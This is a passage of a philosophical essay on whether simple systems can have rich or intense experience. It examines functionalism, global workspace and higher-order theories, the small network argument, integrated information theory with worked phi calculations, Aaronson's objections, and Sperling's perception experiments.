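Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras (2022), in *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence*, make the bolder claim that the two properties are independent. They point out that computer programs have beaten the best human players at Go, apparently without being conscious, while people whose disabilities make them much worse at such problems are conscious. The argument assumes that the programs feel nothing, which someone who links consciousness to intelligence could deny. Exceptions also don't show that two properties are independent. Height, for example, is a good guide to weight even though some tall people weigh less than some short people.

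### The functionalist limit on richness

Functionalists can argue that a simple system could not have rich experiences:

1. Two experiences can differ only if the difference between them can affect what the system does or what other states it enters.
2. In a system with few capacities, few differences can have such effects.
3. So the system's experiences cannot be very rich.

Suppose a creature can only tell hot from cold, light from dark and wet from dry. At any moment its experience can have at most three elements, such as hot, light and dry, and it can have at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different experiences. Each further distinction adds one element and doubles the number of possible experiences, so a creature with 20 distinctions could have just over a million different experiences, but none would have more than 20 elements. Such a creature couldn't experience a busy street as we do, because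 thousands of different streets would affect it in the same way.

How tight the limit is depends on which effects count. Suppose a burglar alarm rings whenever any of the million pixels in its camera changes. The alarm either rings or stays silent, but the camera can be in a vast number of states. Seth includes a system's internal organisation in its functional organisation, so a functionalist could say that the pixels count, but probably shouldn't, because nothing else in the alarm depends on which pixel changed. An animal that compared signals from all over its skin before reducing them to a single command to pull away would be a harder case, and its experience might be richer than its behaviour suggests.

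Anyone who rejects functionalism can reject the first premise. Integrated information theory, for example, implies that a system with the right internal structure can have rich experience even if it does almost nothing.

The argument limits intensity much less than richness. A creature whose only states are "in pain" and "not in pain" can't tell a mild pain from a severe one, so its resolution (the number of levels of intensity it can tell apart) is low. But its one pain could still feel like a pinprick or like a severe burn, just as a switch with two positions can control a dim bulb or a floodlight.

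### Is intensity a matter of priority?

A functionalist might reply that intensity is also a functional role. Someone with a slight headache goes on reading, while someone with a severe one stops to look for a painkiller. Perhaps a severe pain is simply one that takes priority over most other motives.

Pain's priority over other motives doesn't seem to measure its intensity in an animal with only one motive, just as an election with one candidate doesn't measure that candidate's popularity. If an animal wants only to escape from heat, its pain takes priority over everything else it wants, but only because it wants nothing else. If that were enough to make pain severe, the animal's pain would, oddly, be as severe as any pain could be, however gently it pulled away.

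We can sometimes compare the strength of an animal's pain with that of another motive, such as hunger. If an animal crosses a hot surface for food after two days without eating, but not after one, its pain is stronger than one day's hunger and weaker than two days'. But this compares the pain only with the animal's own hunger, and a different animal might make the same choices even if all its feelings were much fainter. A strict functionalist would deny that the two animals could differ in this way, while someone who thinks intensity is more than a functional role would say they could.

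In people, too, it seems that a pain can be intense without taking priority over other motives. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child ignores the pain of severe burns. A functionalist could say that a pain's intensity depends on how strong another motive must be to override it, rather than on whether one does. This explains the father's case, because very few motives would have been strong enough, but it doesn't resolve the case of the animal that has no other motives.

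Functionalism leaves open whether the heat-avoiding animal could have intense pain until someone can say which functional role defines intensity. The animal could have intense pain if intensity is how fast and hard a pain makes a creature pull away, but not if it is how much a pain disrupts thinking, planning and learning, because the animal would have none of these to disrupt.

### What three theories of consciousness require

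Some theories do specify a role. In Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, groups of neurons compete, and the winner broadcasts its information to the rest of the brain. Information is conscious when it has been broadcast. Evidence for the theory comes from masking experiments, in which a second picture shown just after the first can prevent people from seeing the first. When people do see the first picture, activity spreads more widely through the cortex.

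Higher-order theories require the brain to represent its own perceptions, while recurrent processing theory requires only that neural signals also travel back from later stages of processing to earlier ones.

All three theories draw on research on humans, but none of these requirements includes a human brain or a minimum number of neurons. In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) point out that two outlying neurons connected to a small workspace with feedback would satisfy global workspace theory. We can build a similar network and follow what it does.

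The network has a heat sensor and a food sensor, and each sends its signal to its own unit in the workspace. At each step, a workspace unit's activity equals its sensor's signal minus the other workspace unit's activity at the previous step, or zero if the result is negative. Suppose the heat signal is 0.8, the food signal is 0.5, and both workspace units start at zero.

| Step | Heat unit | Food unit |
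|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 |

After the fifth step the numbers stop changing, and the heat unit has won the competition. It then sends its signal to three more units, which pull back the legs, stop the mouth from feeding and store a brief memory of what happened. Because the winning information has reached every part of the network that can use it, the network literally has a global workspace. It also has feedback, because the workspace units act on each other. We can add an eighth unit that switches on whenever the heat unit wins. This unit represents the fact that the network is registering heat, which is a very basic form of what higher-order theories require.

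These eight units meet a literal version of all three requirements, but few people would believe that the network is in pain.

### The small network argument

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) turned this kind of example into a general objection in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. The table lists the small networks they describe for several proposed explanations of consciousness.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | Small network that has it |
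|---|---|
| Feedback | Two neurons connected to each other |
| A loop between perception and action | Two neurons that work like a thermostat, one sensing and one switching |
| Synchronised firing | Three neurons connected to each other |
| A competition that settles on a winner | Seven neurons: three inputs, three competitors and possibly one controller |
| Complexity | Nine neurons in three clusters |

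Their argument is as follows:

1. For each proposed basis, there is a network of fewer than ten neurons that has it.
2. If having it were enough for consciousness, that network would be conscious.
3. The network is not conscious.
4. So having it is not enough for consciousness.

Herzog and colleagues think feedback and complexity are parts of a complete condition for experience that nobody has yet stated.

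The third premise is only an intuition that something lacks experience, and Roelofs and Buchanan say we shouldn't trust intuitions of that kind. Without this premise, we have to conclude either that some networks of fewer than ten neurons are conscious, so an extremely simple system can have experience, or that the theories are incomplete and we can't yet use them to determine how simple a conscious system could be. Doerig and colleagues present the argument as a choice of this kind, and use it as one of four tests of 13 influential theories.

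### Accepting that small networks are conscious

Some theorists accept that small networks are conscious. According to Herzog and colleagues, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme credits such networks with an "almost vanishing" kind of consciousness. *Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness* goes further and treats a person's behaviour as the combined output of "a chorus of minds", each belonging to a different neuron.

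As Roelofs and Buchanan explain, panpsychists argue that humans evolved, and that each human develops in the womb, too gradually for consciousness to appear suddenly. This is a reason to think that much simpler systems are conscious, but it leaves open how intense their experiences are. If feedback makes a process conscious, it doesn't follow that feedback between two neurons produces a fainter feeling than feedback between two billion. The extra neurons might add content, or produce more experiences, without making any of them more intense. Anyone who claims that a tiny network is barely conscious therefore needs a theory of intensity as well as a theory of consciousness.

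If small networks can be conscious, it is also hard to say how many consciousnesses there are. Herzog and colleagues imagine connecting two separate conscious networks of three neurons each. The result might be one consciousness, still two, or several new ones belonging to new groups of neurons. A human brain has more than ten billion neurons, so it might contain billions of conscious networks. Doerig and colleagues say a theory would then have to explain why a person seems to have only one consciousness.

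They also argue that researchers can't determine from data which small networks are conscious. Researchers test theories on people by comparing brain activity when someone sees a picture and when she misses it. No comparable test exists for a network of nine neurons, because nobody has an independent way of telling when it is conscious.

### Adding a condition about size or complexity

Another reply is that the networks are too small to be conscious. Herzog and colleagues answer by imagining ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to its neighbours. There is no obvious reason to think this row is more likely to be conscious than a row of three. Doerig and colleagues add that if millions of neurons all do the same thing, the whole network behaves like a single neuron.

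Complexity is a more promising condition, but nine neurons can satisfy at least one version of it, which Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998. Their version requires a cluster of neurons with loose connections to the rest of the network and many possible internal states. Herzog and colleagues arrange nine neurons in three clusters of three, with very weak connections between clusters. They suppose that each neuron's state consists of *p* binary digits, which gives it 2^*p* possible states. The neurons in a cluster agree on the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in 50, and so on, halving the time at each vote. The total time in milliseconds is

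100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2^*p* = 200 × (1 − 1/2^*p*),

which is less than 200 however large *p* is. With ten digits, each neuron has 1,024 possible states and a cluster reaches agreement in 199.8 milliseconds.

The example shows that the formal definition is too easy to satisfy, but it doesn't show that a simple system could be this complex. The tenth vote would have to take about a fifth of a millisecond, while a single nerve impulse lasts about one millisecond. A neuron that has 1,024 states and can vote on each digit separately is also complicated, so most of the network's complexity is inside its nine parts.

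A theory could instead require several things at once. The eight-unit network satisfies literal versions of three theories, so combining undemanding conditions does little to exclude simple systems, but combining more demanding ones might. According to attention schema theory, a brain attributes consciousness to itself because it has a simplified model of its own attention. Doerig and colleagues think such a model plausibly needs a reasonable level of complexity, so the small network argument may not apply to this theory. Nobody has worked out whether the minimum would be closer to a thousand neurons or a billion. Doerig and colleagues also warn that an ingredient added to a theory to avoid the argument may explain consciousness better than the original theory does.

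### Restricting the theories to brains like ours

A defender of global workspace theory could say that a real workspace must resemble the one in a human brain. This excludes the toy network, but it is unclear what else it excludes. Henry Shevlin calls this difficulty the specificity problem in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021). Most scientific theories of consciousness are hard to apply to animals or machines, because their architecture is unlikely to match a human's exactly. SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* (2022), a blog post about Shevlin's paper, asks how simple global sharing can be, and whether a workspace needs planning, self-awareness or memory of past events.

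Suppose a snail's nervous system broadcasts information but the snail can't plan. Whether the snail is conscious then depends on whether consciousness requires planning as well as broadcasting. We can't easily settle this by studying healthy, awake people, because their brains do both. Birch argues that there may be no right answer, at least if one form of materialism is true, because the term "phenomenal consciousness" might not refer to any one of several properties that always occur together in fully conscious humans but not in other animals.

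Doerig and colleagues compare the problem to explaining Microsoft Word. Someone could accurately describe how Word works on a Windows computer without knowing which other machines could run it. Some researchers think human consciousness depends on loops of activity between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Even if they are right, an animal without a thalamus might perform the same function in another way.

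Theories that avoid either the small network argument or the specificity problem tend to run into the other. For example, if a higher-order thought is just one stage of processing that represents another, any two-stage computer program is conscious. If the thought must be sophisticated, the theory seems to rule out many animals, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* reports. *Consciousness at sea* raises the broader worry that choosing a theory can exclude or include animals before anyone has examined them. *When philosophical nuance matters* adds that an organisation like ours may be neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness in other beings.

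*The search for invertebrate consciousness* argues that researchers cannot avoid choosing a theory by looking for behavioural signs of consciousness instead. To exclude bacteria, plants or nematode worms, they would have to know the minimum requirements for consciousness, which are harder to establish than sufficient conditions. Shevlin recommends a compromise in which researchers use theories and behavioural evidence to correct each other. This could work for bees, which behave in many different ways, but much less well for an animal that only pulls away from heat.

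## Integrated information theory: high consciousness in systems that do almost nothing

Integrated information theory starts from experience and works out what a physical system must be like to have it, whereas most theories of consciousness start from something brains do, such as broadcasting information or monitoring their own perceptions. The resulting conditions don't include behaviour or intelligence, so a system could meet them while doing almost nothing. The theory dates from 2004, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, and its supporters have since revised the mathematics several times.

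### From experience to physical causes

The theory begins with features that every conceivable experience supposedly has. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* illustrates them with someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The theory then turns each feature into a requirement that a physical system must meet to have an experience.

| Feature of experience | In the bedroom | Requirement on the physical system |
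|---|---|---|
| It exists for the subject | The scene appears to the person waking up | Its parts affect one another, not only the outside world |
| It is specific | The wall looks white, not some other way | Its present state picks out a particular cause and effect |
| It is unitary | The left and right sides appear together | It has this cause and effect only as a whole |
| It is definite | The scene leaves out the wall behind the person's head | It has a border, with some parts inside and the rest outside |
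| It has structure | The body is on the bed, and the bed is in the room | Groups of its parts have their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

The list leaves out a sense of self, the passing of time, will and mood, because we can conceive of an experience without any of them. Supporters think the list is complete and conclude that any system that meets the five requirements is conscious. The theory can therefore count very simple systems as conscious.

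Even a complete list of the features that all experiences share may not be a sufficient condition for experience. Every flame is hot and bright, but so is a light bulb, which isn't a flame. A supporter would say that heat and brightness are only signs of a flame, while the five features are what experience consists of. But even if that is right, it doesn't follow that causes and effects with a matching structure are enough to produce experience.

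### How much a cut destroys

A system with two lamps, A and B, is enough to show how the theory measures unity. At each step, each lamp copies what the other was doing at the step before. Both are on now, so both will certainly be on at the next step. If we knew nothing about their present state, the probability would be only 1/4, because there are four possible states. The theory measures the effect of the present state as

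p(effect | present state) × log₂ [p(effect | present state) / p(effect)],

where p(effect) is the probability of the effect when all present states are equally likely. For the lamps this is 1 × log₂ (1 ÷ 1/4) = 2. The unit is the ibit, or intrinsic bit. A similar calculation for the cause of the present state also gives 2 ibits.

The next step is to cut the system by replacing some of the signals between its parts with random noise.

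| Cut | Probability that both lamps are on next | Effect information destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Signal from A to B | 1/2 | 1 ibit |
| Signals in both directions | 1/4 | 2 ibits |

The theory measures integrated information at the system's weakest point, the cut that destroys the least information relative to the number of connections it could affect. Here, every cut destroys 1 ibit per connection. When cuts tie, the theory uses the one that destroys more in total, so the integrated information of the two lamps is 2 ibits. Version 4.0 calls this quantity φₛ (small phi).

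If lamp A did not respond to lamp B, cutting the signal from B to A would change nothing, and φₛ would be zero. So a group of parts counts as a single system only if every part affects the rest and is affected by it. A third lamp that copied A without affecting anything would not belong to the system.

Often several overlapping groups have some integrated information, but under the theory only the group with the highest φₛ counts as a complex. The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes a network of six units with a φₛ of 0.15. Four of those units have a φₛ of 0.27 by themselves, so only those four form the main complex, even though all six work together closely.

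### How much structure a system has

φₛ determines whether a group of parts is a single system. The amount of consciousness is a different quantity, Φ, with a capital phi. In version 3.0, Φ also measured the difference made by a system's weakest cut, as *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* explains. In version 4.0, it is a sum over the system's internal structure, although working out each term still involves a cut.

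The terms are of two kinds. The first, a distinction, is a part or group of parts with its own cause and effect inside the system. Lamp A is a distinction because, if it is on, B must have been on before and will be on next. Lamp B is also a distinction, and each is worth 1 ibit. The pair isn't a further distinction, because it has no effect beyond those of A and B separately.

A relation is an overlap between causes or effects. The cause and the effect of lamp A both consist of B being on, and this overlap contributes 1 ibit. The cause and the effect of lamp B both consist of A being on, which contributes another 1 ibit. So the system has two distinctions and two relations of 1 ibit each, and Φ = 4 ibits.

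Φ depends much more on how the units are connected than on how many there are. *IIT 4.0* compares a ring and a lattice, each with six units, one on and five off. In the ring, each unit copies the one before it with about 98% reliability, so each of the six distinctions contributes 0.956 ibits. Each of four overlaps adds 0.478, for a Φ of about 7.65 ibits. The lattice has many cross-connections between units that respond differently, which give it 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations. Its Φ is 11,452 ibits, roughly 1,500 times that of the ring.

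The number of relations can grow extremely fast as units are added. An ideally connected system of *n* units could have up to 2^*n* − 1 distinctions, and any set of distinctions could be related. Ten units could have up to 1,023 distinctions and 2^1023 − 1 relations, a number with 308 digits. A network far smaller than a snail's nervous system could therefore have an enormous Φ. But we can't say whether it would exceed a human's, because nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain.

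### Three ways to count to eight

*IIT 4.0* also describes three networks that could control a tollbooth. Each opens the gate after eight coins and then starts again. Each has three units that are either on or off, so it has eight possible states, and every coin moves it to the next state. The networks behave identically and go through equivalent sequences of internal states, but after the first coin, their integrated information differs.

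| Network | φₛ | Φ | What is inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 2 ibits | 21.01 ibits | Six distinctions and many relations |
| Sparse | 2 ibits | 3.64 ibits | Fewer distinctions and relations |
| Split | 0 | No single value for the whole | Three small complexes, each with a low Φ |

The networks represent the number of coins with different on-off patterns, which they produce using different connections. The table compares two common kinds of counter to show how these differences can matter. Each pattern lists the states of units A, B and C in order, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

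| Coins so far | Binary counter | Shift register |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 110 | 101 |
| 4 | 001 | 110 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 |
| 6 | 011 | 011 |
| 7 | 111 | 001 |

In the binary counter, A changes with every coin, B changes if A is on, and C changes if A and B are both on. B and C never affect A, so cutting their outputs to A changes nothing, and φₛ is zero. In the shift register, B copies A and C copies B, while A's next state depends on all three units. The units influence one another in a loop, so every cut removes some of that influence. The machine responds to coins in the same way with either counter inside, so a driver using it couldn't tell which one it had.

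The split network has the same weakness as the binary counter, since its connections run only from A to B and C. The rich and sparse networks are both single systems with the same φₛ, but the rich network's parts have more causes and effects of their own. According to the theory, the rich network therefore has more experience than the sparse one, although both only count coins.

### Experience in a system where nothing happens

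Some conscious systems may do even less than count. *IIT 4.0* compares three conditions of a five-unit network. Φ is 22.26 ibits when unit E is on, and only somewhat lower when E is off but still able to turn on. When E is stuck off, Φ falls to 3.35 ibits and E is no longer part of the complex.

In integrated information theory, a silent unit can contribute to experience as long as it could have been active, just as a phone that isn't ringing shows that nobody is calling as long as it works. So a system in which every unit is silent could have a richly structured experience. *IIT 4.0* suggests that this experience might feel like empty space or the "pure presence" that some meditators describe. Supporters of the theory make a similar prediction about a silent but healthy human cortex, though it is hard to test.

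### A great deal of ability without experience

Systems with no feedback have a φₛ of zero, however complicated they are. Tononi and Koch (2015) therefore hold that complex feed-forward networks, in which signals travel only one way, are not conscious, though some very simple systems are.

Feed-forward systems can still do a lot. Consider a button that turns a lamp on and off. One gate can control the lamp if its output feeds back into it, because it only has to keep track of whether the lamp is on. A feed-forward system could do the same for the first thousand presses by recording each press in a long chain of gates and checking whether the total is odd. This takes far more gates, but no signal returns to an earlier one. *IIT 4.0* applies the same idea to any system with discrete states and time steps, and concludes that an unconscious feed-forward system could reproduce all the behaviour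 of a conscious one.

Computers with feedback are a harder case. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) modelled a basic stored-program computer and used it to simulate a simpler system of on-off units. The computer reproduced everything the simpler system did, but according to the theory, the two were not equivalent in experience. They also showed that this result didn't depend on what the simpler system did. They conclude that even a computer that simulated the neurons in a person's brain might not have that person's experience.

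*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) gives the more everyday example of a camera, which can keep a moving dot in view much as a person's eyes do. This ability alone is no reason to think the camera has anything like our experience of space.

If the theory is right, the lattice of six units would have a lot of experience despite having almost no ability. The theory also implies that a feed-forward machine could have every human ability without having any experience as a whole.

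### Aaronson's objection

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Scott Aaronson argues that integrated information theory attributes far more consciousness to some trivial machines than to people. He accepts that integrated information might be necessary for consciousness, but thinks it clearly isn't sufficient.

He uses a simplified version of Φ based on an early definition. He divides a system into parts A and B, and measures how many bits of uncertainty there are in B's next state when A's present state is random and B's is fixed. He calls this EI(A→B), and defines

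Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).

The weakest cut is the one with the lowest Φ(A, B) per element in the smaller part, and the system's Φ is the total Φ(A, B) for that cut. If Φ(A, B) were not divided by the number of elements in the smaller part, the weakest cut would often separate a single gate from all the others.

In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson compares different arrangements of XOR gates, which detect whether their two inputs differ. Ignoring constant factors, Φ is the number of wires that cross the weakest cut. Cutting one wire in the middle splits a line of gates, so Φ stays constant however long the line is. Cutting a square grid of *n* gates down the middle severs one wire in each row, so Φ grows as √*n*. An expander is a network in which each gate has only a few wires, perhaps three, but every large group of gates has many wires leading out of it. Any cut has to sever many of these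 wires, so Φ grows in proportion to *n*.

| Arrangement of a million gates | Wires across the weakest cut | Approximate Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 1 |
| Grid, 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expander | A fixed fraction of 1,000,000 | 100,000, if the fraction is a tenth |

A grid would need 10 billion gates to match this expander, and no line ever could. None of the three networks does anything intelligent.

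Aaronson's original example uses the mathematics used to protect DVDs against scratches. A machine takes *n* numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and calculates its value at *n* points. Every output depends on every input. With a slight change to the calculation, Φ equals half the information in the system. Aaronson says that with around 100 trillion numbers, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible limit on the Φ of a human brain.

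The calculation is feed-forward, so later versions of the theory would give it a Φ of zero. Aaronson replies that the machine could feed its outputs back in as inputs and repeat the calculation. His figures don't carry over exactly to version 4.0, because his measure is closer to φₛ than to the new Φ. But version 4.0 still has the problem, since it attributes thousands of ibits to six units in a lattice.

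### Tononi and the blank wall

In the reply that Aaronson discusses, Tononi agreed that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that an ordinary square grid would be too. He dismissed the appeal to common sense by comparing it to the old belief about the sun.

He also tried to make a conscious grid seem less strange by describing what it is like to look at a blank wall. The experience seems empty but has a lot of structure. We are aware of many locations at once, and immediately see that one is to the left of another or that two are close together. Tononi argues that something physical must account for these relationships, and that a grid has the right structure because the connections between its elements match the relationships between points in space, whether the elements are on or off.

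Aaronson objects that a rope also has structure. We can see that one point on it is to the left of another, and that a third lies between them. Yet under the theory, a line of gates has almost no consciousness because it isn't integrated enough. By Aaronson's measure, a large grid isn't very integrated either. The Φ of a million-gate grid is 0.1% of the number of gates, and the Φ of a trillion-gate grid is 0.0001%.

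In the example of the wall, Tononi also assumes that we experience all the spatial relationships at once. Perhaps we experience only a few and work out the others when we need them. If so, the experience may have much less structure than he thinks, and there is less for a grid to explain.

### Calibrating a theory

Aaronson's main reply to the comparison with the sun is that a theory of consciousness has to agree with the clearest cases. If a new thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice, we throw away the thermometer, because part of what we mean by "hot" is that boiling water is hotter than ice. Similarly, part of what we mean by "conscious" is that awake people are conscious and DVD players aren't. A theory can surprise us about fish or coma patients, but if it gets the clearest cases wrong, it must be measuring something other than consciousness.

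Aaronson doesn't object to the theory's implication that everything has a small amount of consciousness. Lord Kelvin's contemporaries might have been surprised to learn that even very cold objects contain some heat. But in *Integrated Information Theory*, Aaronson says that claiming an expander is more conscious than a person is like claiming that an ice cube is hotter than the sun.

The comparison with temperature is fair for people, but less so for the grid. We can check independently that boiling water is hotter than ice, for example by using the water to melt the ice. We have no such check on our judgement that a grid feels nothing. Roelofs and Buchanan gave reasons to distrust judgements of this kind about unfamiliar systems, though distrusting the judgement doesn't give us evidence that the grid is conscious.

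### The unconscious cerebellum

Tononi argues that the theory should be judged by how well it explains facts about the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex about 16 billion, yet removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness, while removing the cortex eliminates it. The theory can explain this because the cerebellum consists of many modules with few connections between them. In *IIT 4.0*, a network of three weakly linked pairs likewise breaks up into three complexes, each with a low Φ.

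Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum isn't conscious, since it might have rich experiences that the rest of the brain has no access to. This seems implausible, but Tononi has told us not to trust our intuitions about the grid. If matching common sense about the cerebellum counts in the theory's favor, contradicting common sense about the grid should count against it.

Someone who has lost her cerebellum can report that her experience has hardly changed. This is evidence that the cerebellum contributes little to her experience, whether or not it has any of its own, so it still supports the theory's account of which part of the brain matters to the person reporting. But it doesn't support the claim that every system with the same kind of organisation is conscious. We can't get such a report from a grid, and other theories can also explain why the cortex matters more than the cerebellum.

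### Does Φ have a single value?

Aaronson's DVD example also exposes a problem with the early definition of Φ, which didn't say which cut to use when several were equally weak relative to the size of the smaller part. In his original calculation, all possible cuts tied in this way. With 1,000 numbers of about 20 bits each, some cuts give a Φ of 40 bits and others give 20,000. To get a single answer, Aaronson had to repeat each of half the rows of the calculation, which made the outputs less varied. This made one cut weaker than all the others and gave a Φ of 10,000 bits. Oddly, he had to make the system less integrated to guarantee it a high Φ.

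Version 4.0 has rules for ties. The two lamps could have a φₛ of 1 or 2 ibits, and they get 2 only because one rule favours the larger total. If two overlapping groups tie for the highest φₛ, another rule excludes both and selects the next best group that has no rival. Such rules can make the answer unique, but their supporters also need to show that they follow from features of experience. The two-lamp rule rests on the principle that what exists is whatever exists the most, and that principle isn't obvious from an experience such as looking at a white wall.

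*System Integrated Information* defends version 4.0 by pointing out that its measure of intrinsic information is the only one that satisfies several of the theory's requirements. This answers the charge that the formula is arbitrary, at least for someone who accepts how the theory states those requirements, but the formula can still produce tied results.

The figures also changed between drafts. The preprint of *IIT 4.0* gave the six-unit lattice a Φ of 6,747 ibits, compared with 11,452 in the published version. In the preprint, the five-unit network had a higher Φ when unit E was off than when it was on. The published version reverses this, so the two versions imply opposite answers about which state involves more experience. The preprint describes the theory as work in progress, so revisions are to be expected.

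### Functionalist replies

Functionalists can accept some of the theory's results about the coin counters. The three networks behave the same way and go through equivalent sequences of overall states, but their units affect one another differently. A functionalist who thinks the roles of internal parts matter can therefore say that the networks might differ in experience, so the example is a problem only for versions of functionalism that ignore those roles.

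Computer simulations are a harder case, because a detailed simulation of a brain also reproduces the roles of individual neurons. Each simulated neuron has a state in memory that changes by the same rules as in the brain. For a functionalist, this may be all that matters. One reader of Aaronson's blog suggested keeping Φ but calculating it for the simulated neurons instead of the computer's circuits. A simulated brain could then be as conscious as a real one.

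Aaronson replies that we can describe the same computer in terms of electrons, transistors, program instructions or the overall algorithm, and there is no reason to expect the same Φ at each level. Tononi avoids this problem by insisting that Φ be calculated from physical components. Version 4.0 of the theory also uses the level of physical detail that gives the highest φₛ. This rule is definite, but a functionalist will ask why the physical description should take priority over the others.

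According to integrated information theory, silent neurons contribute to experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this isn't enough to set brains apart from computers or rule out conscious machines, because a zero in an artificial neural network also carries information, and so does an artificial neuron that isn't firing.

If we simulated a woman's brain perfectly, the simulation would insist that it was conscious and give the same reasons as she does. A further worry about integrated information theory is that it implies she could be right and the simulation wrong, even though the same pattern of processing led both to say it. Aaronson finds it bizarre that experience could depend on such details of physical organisation, but says he could accept it if the theory were successful enough in other ways. The same possibility is the basis for the unfolding argument,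 which casts doubt on whether the theory can be tested at all.

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* argues that the outcome of the dispute will depend on which theory better explains human consciousness, not on how sophisticated machines become. That is reasonable, but a theory could explain human consciousness well and still be wrong about grids. Tests on people, such as measuring the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, compare states of a brain that has many other properties besides a high Φ.

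### What follows for simple systems

If integrated information theory is true, a system with almost no abilities could have a great deal of experience, depending on how its parts affect one another. But this wouldn't apply to simple systems in general. For example, if an animal pulls away from heat because a signal travels one way from its skin to its muscles, that pathway would have a φₛ of zero and feel nothing as a whole. The animal might still be conscious if other parts of its nervous system formed a complex, but its reaction to heat would not be evidence of this.

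A high Φ would also not mean intense pain. The lattice of six units might have an experience with many elements and no pain. It isn't clear which dimension of experience Φ measures, though *IIT 4.0* describes it as the amount of content, which sounds more like richness than intensity. The theory's supporters have used it to explain how space feels, and have begun similar work on the flow of time and on objects. To apply the theory to suffering, they would have to identify which features of a system's causal structure make a pain severe.

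If integrated information theory is false, we can learn very little from its calculations about which systems have experience. The calculations do show that someone can state a precise theory on which a system's amount of experience need not match its abilities, but we could conceive of such a mismatch without the mathematics.

Virgil Griffith, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory under Christof Koch, takes an intermediate position. He agrees with Aaronson that Φ in its current form can at most be necessary for consciousness. On that view, a feed-forward machine with every human ability would still feel nothing. A lattice or grid might also feel nothing, because a high Φ would not be enough for consciousness. The argument for rich experience in simple systems therefore depends on the claim that integrated information is sufficient for consciousness, which is the part of the theory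 with the least evidence.

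## Perception experiments: whether people experience more than they can use

One reason to doubt that a simple system could have rich experience is that perhaps no being experiences more than it can use. Psychologists have tried to find out whether this is true of people, mostly by showing them more letters, shapes or colours than they can report.

### Sperling's letters

People who see a dozen letters for a twentieth of a second often insist that they saw more than they can name. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, points out that asking them what they saw can't show whether they are right, because they would have to report what they have already forgotten.

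Sperling showed people cards with three rows of four letters and numbers. As the card disappeared, a high, middle or low tone signalled which row to write down. People couldn't predict the tone, so the share of the row they got right is an estimate of the share of the whole card they still had available. A school exam similarly estimates how much a student knows from a few questions she didn't know in advance. If someone averages three out of four symbols for each row, about nine of the twelve were available.

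Sperling tested five people over many sessions. The table gives their average results for the cards with twelve symbols.

| Task | Share correct | Symbols available out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Write one row, tone 0.05 seconds before the card appears | 82% | 9.8 |
| Write one row, tone as the card disappears | 76% | 9.1 |
| Write one row, tone one second later | 38% | 4.6 |
| Write the whole card | 36% | 4.3 |

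So people had about nine symbols available when the card disappeared, but they could write down only about four, and they lost most of the extra symbols within a second. When Sperling asked for whole cards, people wrote down about as many letters after seeing them for 15 milliseconds as for 500. How much they could hold on to, rather than how much they could take in, limited their reports. Psychologists call the large but short-lived store iconic memory.

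Sperling counted a symbol only if it was in the right position, and he calculated that guessing could add at most about 0.4 of a symbol, so lucky guesses can't explain the result. But information can be available without being experienced, just as the thousands of numbers in a phone book on the shelf are available to someone who isn't thinking of any of them.

### Block's overflow argument

Ned Block thinks that the people in Sperling's experiment experienced all or nearly all of the letters. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* sets out his reasoning. People say it felt as if they saw all the letters, and their answers after the tone show that their visual systems held the information needed to see them, yet they can report only three to five. Block concludes that experience "overflows" access, meaning that we experience more at one moment than we can make available for reasoning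 and report.

A person could have reported any row if the tone had picked it, so every letter was accessible. Block therefore distinguishes content that could enter the brain's workspace from content that is already in it, and *Visual Attention Modulates Phenomenal Consciousness* quotes his remark that "the capacity of phenomenology is greater than that of the workspace". Block claims that people experience many things that they could use one at a time but not all together.

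The trace Sperling measured lasted less than a second, and part of it may have been a fading image. *Visual memory* gives the example of a glowing ember that seems to leave a trail when someone swings it in the dark. Sperling told people that they might hear the tone while the flash was fading. They may have looked at the right part of the image before it was gone.

Later experiments found traces that last too long for this explanation. Rogier Landman, Henk Spekreijse and Victor Lamme (2003) showed people eight rectangles, some upright and some lying flat, for half a second. After a blank interval, the rectangles came back and one of them might have turned. People could keep track of about four. But if a line pointed to the relevant rectangle during the blank interval, they performed as if they had kept track of nearly all eight, even when the line appeared a second and a half after the rectangles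 disappeared. Ilja Sligte, Steven Scholte and Lamme (2008) used up to 32 shapes and found that people still had extra information four seconds later. They called this memory fragile because a new picture in the same place can erase it.

Lamme interprets these results in terms of recurrent processing theory, according to which access requires attention but experience doesn't. But the long delay can also count against Block, because a trace that lasts for four seconds looks more like memory than like a fading image that we still see. At any given moment, we don't experience most of what we remember, such as a childhood address.

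### Three accounts of what people see before the tone

Everyone in this debate accepts Sperling's numbers. They disagree about what people experience in the moment before the tone.

| Account | Experience before the tone | What the tone does |
|---|---|---|
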